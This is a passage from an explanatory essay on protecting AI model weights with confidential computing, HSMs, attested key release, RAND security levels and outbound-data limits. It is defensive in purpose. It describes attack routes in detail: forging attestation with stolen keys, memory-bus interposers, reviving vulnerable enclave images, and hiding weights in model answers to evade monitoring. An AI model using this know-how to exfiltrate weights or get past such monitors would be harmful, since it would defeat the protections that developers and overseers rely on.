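To accept only machines in reputable data centres, a network must be able to recognise them, but standard TDX quotes don't identify the data centre. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential VMs, so someone could start the same firmware at home and get a quote that looks like one from Google Cloud. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature, but this makes the attestation chain more complicated, and customers find it hard to audit.

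Intel specifies a *Platform Ownership Endorsement*, in which an operator signs the identifier of a server it controls. Resetting the server's SGX keys changes the identifier, so an old endorsement won't cover new quotes. When the essay appeared, the tools were not yet available, and its author knew of no equivalent for SEV-SNP. Proof of Cloud, a joint effort by several blockchain projects, instead sends people to confirm that a provider has a particular processor in its possession. This doesn't require the provider's signature, but someone has to check every processor.

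Such endorsements would have stopped most of the published demonstrations, which used machines in the researchers' laboratories, but they do not protect against a provider that attacks its own servers.

### Why an HSM can react and a server can't

An HSM like the IBM 4758 has no exposed memory bus, because its processor and memory sit inside one package that erases its secrets when it detects tampering. A TEE server has no tamper sensors around its memory slots, and its memory modules are designed to be removable.

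Operators could put a server in a sealed, self-erasing case, but replacing a failed module would then require either destroying the keys inside or trusting someone to open the case safely. Cooling would also be difficult, as it was for the IBM 4758. Some HSMs also lack self-erasing protection, including the YubiHSM 2 when it is unplugged.

Keeping long-lived keys in an HSM and giving the TEE only short-lived ones limits what an attacker can steal with an interposer. However, the HSM's casing doesn't protect a key that the system releases to anyone with a valid quote, because an attacker with a stolen PCK can forge a valid quote and request the key.

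### Hardware remedies and their cost

The most complete known remedy is to combine an integrity tree with encryption that changes on every write, as early SGX did. This would make TEE.fail's dictionary useless and let the processor detect DDRop's missing writes. In a simple design with an 8-byte counter for every 64-byte line, the counters take up one-eighth as much space as the memory they protect. If each higher layer is an eighth the size of the one below, the whole tree needs about one-seventh, or 146 GB for a server with 1 TB, before any authentication tags. Reads also slow down when a needed part of the tree is not in the processor's cache. *TEE Anchor* cites performance as part of the reason Intel discontinued the early version and, as of 2026, describes waiting for a hardware fix as unrealistic.

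Changing the ciphertext without adding a tree would add less overhead and stop attacks that only read ciphertext, but old data would still decrypt. TDX's 28-bit tags don't prevent the reuse of old data either, as DDRop's forged measurement shows. With or without a tree, the addresses that Lee and colleagues recorded would remain visible, so programs would still need constant-time code.

Another approach puts some of the protection in the memory module. In *YAVIN* (2026), a proposed design for processing data inside memory, the processor and module share cryptographic state and authenticate their communication over an untrusted bus. If the module also had to confirm each write, an interposer could no longer drop one unnoticed. This could avoid a large integrity tree, but buyers would need new processors and modules, and the TCB would include the module's maker. An attacker could also try to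 open the module.

The Trustless TEE Initiative is funding research into on-chip circuits that regenerate a signing key from tiny manufacturing variations in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. The Ritual essay describes the signing circuit as a four-year programme and the wider effort as costing millions of dollars. Such a circuit would make an extraction like Ermolov's harder, but wouldn't protect a program's data on the memory bus.

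Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its coming Diamond Rapids Xeon processors and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. It will support existing SGX platforms into the early 2030s. TDX currently relies on SGX enclaves to sign its quotes, so Intel will need another place for the signing keys. If it keeps them in memory inside the processor, an interposer will no longer be able to steal them as TEE.fail did. The customer's data will still cross the bus, and protecting it requires a new memory encryption engine.

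## How the hardware is used to protect model weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they determine how it behaves. Copying them is far cheaper than producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief could also use a stolen model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring.

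An HSM can protect only the key that encrypts a model's weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, while the YubiHSM 2 holds 126 KB, and no ordinary HSM could do the calculations needed to run them. Models run on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once, and an accelerator needs the weights in plaintext. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this, but it isn't yet practical for large models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). A TEE therefore has to protect the weights while the model runs.

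### One deployment, step by step

An AI laboratory that wants to run a 1 TB model on rented servers can use *attested key release*, in which a KMS releases a decryption key only to a TEE whose attestation report passes verification. Someone could still steal the weights at each of the steps below, which combine the design in the white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) with the one in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*.

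1. The laboratory encrypts the weights with a new data key and uploads the encrypted file to cloud storage. Anyone who can read the original file can still copy it, including researchers, administrators of the training cluster and an intruder on the machine that does the encrypting.
2. An HSM or KMS wraps the data key, and the laboratory deletes the unwrapped copy. Anyone who can use the wrapping key, or change the policy that controls it, can now decrypt the weights.
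3. The host starts a confidential VM from an image that contains the software for running the model. The image holds no secrets, because anyone could take it apart. The host can't steal anything yet, but someone who hid malicious code in the image before the laboratory approved it will get the weights later.
4. The VM generates a temporary, or *ephemeral*, key pair. It collects a TDX quote or SEV-SNP report that covers its public key and a nonce from the KMS, along with a report from each GPU. A thief with a stolen attestation key could submit forged evidence from an ordinary computer.
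5. If the evidence passes, the KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the VM's public key and sends it back. The host carries this message but can't read it. The KMS's administrators, or the company that runs it, could release the key to themselves.
6. The VM decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPUs over an encrypted link. The weights pass through the server's main memory on the way, so an attacker who breaks the processor's TEE, with software or an interposer, could copy them or the data key.
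7. The GPUs keep the weights in plaintext in their own memory while the model answers requests, perhaps for weeks. An outsider who finds a bug in the software may be able to read them. A hostile host might also learn something through side channels, although HyperTheft produced replacements only for much smaller models.

The private half of the ephemeral key exists only in the VM's memory, so a thief who records the message in step 5 can't decrypt it after the VM has shut down.

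In NVIDIA's version, a key broker receives the evidence and passes it to a separate attestation service. That service compares the evidence with reference values and can send the parts about NVIDIA or Intel hardware to that manufacturer's online verifier. All of these services belong to the TCB, because a malicious one could approve a fake machine. They must also check that the GPU reports come from the same machine as the VM's report. TEE.fail passed NVIDIA's attestation with a GPU report from an unrelated computer.

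### Where to keep the key

The KMS that releases the key can be in three places, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic find drawbacks in each.

The most convenient place to keep the key that decrypts the weights is the cloud provider's own key management service (KMS), in the laboratory's account, because some of these services can check attestation evidence themselves. But a thief who takes over the laboratory's AWS administrator account can find the encrypted weights in the account's storage, look up the key that protects them and edit the key's policy to permit decryption from the stolen login. The TEE's security makes no difference, because the thief doesn't need to break into it. The provider could also bypass the policy, since it runs the KMS.

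The laboratory can instead run a KMS on its own machine, outside the provider's control, so that a stolen cloud account is no longer enough to obtain the key. The laboratory must then secure that machine, connect it to the rented servers and write software that checks attestation evidence correctly. An HSM can hold the wrapping key, but a typical HSM can't check an attestation report, so an attacker who controls the software that sends requests to the HSM can have it unwrap the data key for anyone.

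A KMS can also run inside the TEE, which generates the key and never releases it. This removes the outside administrator, but some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an enclave that is always on and keeps the key in its encrypted memory. The laboratory would presumably need several such enclaves, since a power failure could otherwise make the weights unreadable. This option also relies entirely on the TEE, because an attacker who breaks into the enclave can read the key without making a suspicious request that an outside KMS could log or refuse.

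With any of these options, the laboratory should log every decryption. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS offline except when a server needs the key. This is practical for a few servers that run for weeks, but a service that starts new servers every hour would need the KMS online almost all the time.

### Anthropic's small trusted loader

Some accelerators don't fully support confidential computing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a post that accompanied the white paper, describes a design for these accelerators. A small program called the loader runs in its own virtual machine. It decrypts the weights and users' prompts, sends them to the accelerator and returns encrypted results. The rest of the inference server runs outside this virtual machine and never handles decrypted weights, so engineers can change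 it often without putting the weights at risk.

The inference server treats the loader as a "virtual accelerator" and sends it programs to run. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which signs them after several engineers review the code. A TPM measures the loader's start-up, and a key server checks the measurements before releasing keys.

With Anthropic's loader, far less code handles the weights than in an ordinary confidential VM, where the whole inference server and its operating system can read them. But a confidential VM also keeps the hypervisor from reading the weights. Anthropic's design adds the hypervisor to the TCB, because the hypervisor isolates the loader from everything else. Anthropic says it will rely on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the building until servers can share encrypted memory with accelerators. The design therefore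 protects the weights much better from an intruder in Anthropic's own inference software than from the cloud provider.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The GPU depends on a confidential VM that uses TDX or SEV-SNP. The VM and the GPU agree on session keys and use them to encrypt the commands and data they exchange over PCIe, the link between the processor and the GPU. The GPU blocks the host from accessing a protected region of GPU memory. It signs attestation reports with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip during manufacture.

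NVIDIA keeps most of the design secret, so outsiders have less information about it than about AMD's secure processor. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together much of NVIDIA's design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip and comparing them with the company's patents.

The GPU's memory is in the same package as its processor, so an attacker can't fit an interposer between them as they could with an ordinary memory module. Opening the package is difficult and would probably destroy the chip. The confidential VM is an easier target, because it holds the plaintext weights before the GPU does and fully controls the GPU's configuration. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights. The server's main processor would just forward encrypted data and wouldn't need a TEE.

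NVIDIA's H100 encrypts traffic over PCIe but not over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). This is a serious gap for large models, which have to be split across several GPUs. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1,464 GB of usable memory (183 GB each), enough for the 1 TB model. *Confidential LLM Inference* says Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory, but NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* mentions only the NVLink encryption, so a customer who needs encrypted memory should ask NVIDIA to confirm it.

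NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Hopper, Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips as supported. The Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends the protection to a full rack of GPUs.

Laboratories also run their models on chips from companies other than NVIDIA. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well, according to *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1, which was written after November 2025 and reports that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. The same model may run on all three kinds of chip, so a thief could target whichever protects the weights least. Before putting sensitive weights on a TPU or Trainium chip, a laboratory should ask whether the chip can attest to its own state, block the host from its memory, and encrypt its links to other chips. If it can't, a design like Anthropic's loader is one way to limit the damage.

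### How much speed it costs

Published measurements of the slowdown from confidential computing range from almost nothing to more than a third, depending mostly on the software. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same B200 server with confidential computing on and off. With well-configured software, the models generated text about 1% to 3% more slowly. With standard software, the loss could reach 30% to 40%.

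Most of the avoidable loss came from the number of commands sent to the GPU. Each one took about 12 microseconds longer with confidential computing on. One program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds up to 2.2 milliseconds:

`185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms`

The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally took 4.51. Programs can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands in advance and submitting it all at once. They can also copy finished tokens back from the GPU in the background, so the GPU doesn't have to wait.

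Loading the weights is slower too. In one test, confidential computing cut the speed of copying data to the GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second. If eight GPUs each loaded an eighth of the 1 TB model at that rate, they would take about 36 seconds instead of two or three. The extra time hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance with confidential computing turned on. Its own tests on B300 GPUs show losses of 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and their length. Yin and Wang (2026), who work for a confidential-computing vendor, measured losses of 13% to 27% on Blackwell and attributed them to the link between the VM and the GPU. Asad and Grunseid work for another such vendor, Confidential.ai, and did not test whether the protection works. Still, performance no longer seems a good reason to leave the feature off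 when serving a model, provided the operator has engineers who can tune the software.

### NVIDIA's reference architectures

In 2026 NVIDIA published two reference architectures for running a model on a server that the model's owner doesn't control, such as one on a customer's premises. One uses a confidential VM, and the other uses Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers. NVIDIA last updated the Kubernetes version in June, according to its *Limitations and Open Questions*. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* details how the VM version divides control among several parties.

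| Party | Controls | Should not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the VM image and the rules for releasing the key | Access to the customer's systems and stored data |
| Customer | What data goes in, where answers go and what the system logs | Plaintext weights or keys |
| Server operator | The host, network and power | Plaintext weights, keys or the VM's memory |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, the verifier's policy and the KMS or HSM | Control of the host or VM |

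The customer and the server operator are often the same company. The key-release authority is the most sensitive role because it can approve a false measurement and hand over the key. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* calls for every release decision to leave a record that identifies the key, the request and the policy version. The logs must not contain prompts, answers or the keys themselves.

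NVIDIA lists bugs in the inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels and physical attacks among the threats the architecture doesn't cover. Physical attacks matter most in the setting the architecture is meant for, where the server is on the customer's premises. The customer could take its time installing an interposer, then steal the attestation key and use it to request the data key. A model provider should therefore choose such customers carefully and use contracts and inspections as well as encryption. It could also keep its most capable models off customers' premises.

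### What RAND's security levels require

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels for model weights by the attackers each should stop. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and malicious insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies, and SL5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

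SL4 calls for four independent layers of security and includes confidential computing. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what RAND asks of the TEE at SL4 and SL5:

- It protects against physical attacks.
- It generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- It runs only code that someone has specified in advance, audited and signed.

Current server TEEs only partly meet the first requirement. Intel and AMD exclude interposer attacks from their threat models, so the laboratory has to add guards and inspections. The second requirement effectively rules out using a key management service (KMS) outside the TEE, including the cloud provider's.

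RAND's interviewees disagreed about much of SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though RAND did not yet consider it ready for production in mid-2024.

Security Level 5 (SL5) requires eight independent layers of security, and RAND said in 2024 that nobody could achieve it yet. RAND recommended developing devices similar to HSMs for machine learning. Such a device would keep the weights inside and offer only a few commands, such as one that accepts text and returns the next token.

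Safe commands are hard to choose, because even a command that reads a single weight lets someone copy the whole model by repeating it often enough. RAND warns that engineers who can choose their own formula for scoring the model's output could use the scores to work out the weights. The PKCS#11 attacks on HSMs similarly combined permitted commands to extract a key. Thiergart and colleagues call this a *composition attack* and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it.

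Their draft standard, published in March 2026 by the non-profit SL5 Task Force, has other requirements that commercial chips don't meet. An accelerator should be able to block the host from its memory without relying on the host's processor, and it should resist physical tampering. Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE to isolate its memory and check its code. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the processor from the TCB. Laboratories could also restrict accelerators to a fixed set of programs verified not to leak the weights, alone or in combination. That wouldn't require the chipmaker's help, but it would take more work from the laboratory.

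RAND's latest proposal, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), is narrower. It says that proven technology is now enough to build an SL5 facility that only runs trained models. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts connected by *data diodes*, which let data flow in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check critical components. The software is fixed, outside connections are limited and few people can enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not suit an ordinary commercial service that updates its software every week, so most of the difficulty RAND described in 2024 seems to remain.

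Efforts to turn these levels into formal standards are at an early stage. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) includes talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the task force's work on SL5.

### What laboratories have deployed

The white paper is a reference design and doesn't describe how Anthropic's servers work. Anthropic wrote that it was building a system based on the loader, but called its post a sketch of early research and said it was too soon to predict which features would result. Limits on how fast data can leave the loader were only a possible future addition.

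The SL5 Task Force also wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft's acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and a deputy chief at Anthropic, with a disclaimer that inclusion doesn't mean endorsement.

According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, its Kubernetes architecture is now generally available, first for H100 and H200 GPUs. General availability means companies can deploy the architecture with NVIDIA's support, but it doesn't show whether any laboratory uses the architecture for its most capable models.

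Some companies already use confidential computing to protect users' data, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute, but this doesn't necessarily protect the model weights. A company can use a TEE to stop its staff from reading prompts and still keep an unencrypted copy of the model elsewhere. A laboratory that says it protects its weights with confidential computing should explain which copies this covers, whether the cloud provider is in the TCB, and who can approve code or release keys.

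### Can encrypted weights be stolen?

A thief can't use an encrypted file of weights without the key, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the thief could keep the file until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Encryption is a much weaker defense against theft in a whole deployment, because the people and programs that use the weights need access to the key or the plaintext.

An attacker who steals an attestation key, as in TEE.fail, can forge the evidence and get the data key without breaking into the laboratory's servers. The KMS can make this harder by accepting requests only from the laboratory's own servers, identified by their chips, and only over the laboratory's private network. The attacker then needs the attestation key of one of those servers and access to the network.

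A bug in the serving code is a more ordinary danger. The VM that handles the weights may contain a Linux kernel, a machine-learning framework such as PyTorch, and code that reads requests from strangers. If an intruder takes over this software, the attestation report will look the same. After fixing the bug, the laboratory also has to remove the old measurement from the KMS's policy, because otherwise a hostile host could start the old image again and request the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

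Insiders who approve code can get the weights without exploiting a bug. In Anthropic's design, the loader runs whatever the build system signs. Reviewers can stop one dishonest engineer from getting a malicious program signed if they notice it, but several colluding reviewers could get one signed, and so could an intruder who controls the build system. Reproducible builds can expose the intruder's changes, but not malicious code that the reviewers approved. Some of RAND's interviewees wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

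Training leaves unencrypted copies of the weights, which a thief can steal without having to decrypt the protected copy. Researchers have to change the weights, test them and study how the model works, and RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research give full access to the weights. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

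The laboratory can destroy the unencrypted copies once it has encrypted the finished model, but this does not prevent theft during training. To protect the weights during that period, it could train inside a TEE from the start. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs, so a run that normally takes 90 days would take about ten days longer, if the figure holds for much larger systems. That delay is significant, but the model's value justifies it if training in a TEE closes the easiest route to the weights.

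### Limiting how fast data can leave

A model's size can also help protect it. A thief who gets into the TEE still has to send out hundreds of gigabytes, and a strict limit on outgoing data can make this take years. The limit has to be enforced outside the machine it protects, or the intruder could switch it off.

For servers that researchers use to experiment with weights, RAND gives an example limit of 400 KB per hour, at which copying a 1 TB model would take about 285 years. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of 1 GB, with at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to copy the model, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months.

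Even this may be too optimistic, because the thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Models often work well with only 4 bits per weight, and part of a model may be useful without the rest. RAND therefore advises laboratories to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. Under that assumption, the 50 accounts could take the 1 TB model in two months.

A server that answers the public can't have such a tight limit. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a service that sends out 1,000 GB a day. An intruder who hid weights in its answers could copy a 1 TB model in about a day. They propose using a separate trusted server to repeat the calculation with the same random seed and check whether the model would have given that answer. They estimate that this would make the theft take more than 200 days. The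 estimate comes from tests on a model with 30 billion weights, so it may not hold for the largest models. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some very slow leaks still escape detection, so such checks can't protect small secrets.

RAND's experts disagreed about output limits more than about most measures. Some thought they were extremely useful and easy to work with, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously disrupt legitimate work. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on every connection out of the area that holds the weights, and would have staff carry larger transfers on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this could rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout the run.

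An output limit also does not protect the data key, which is only 32 bytes. Even at 400 KB per hour, an intruder could send it out in about a third of a second. If the encrypted weights are in ordinary cloud storage, the intruder can download them from there at full speed and decrypt them. The laboratory therefore has to keep the encrypted copies behind the same limit as the plaintext.
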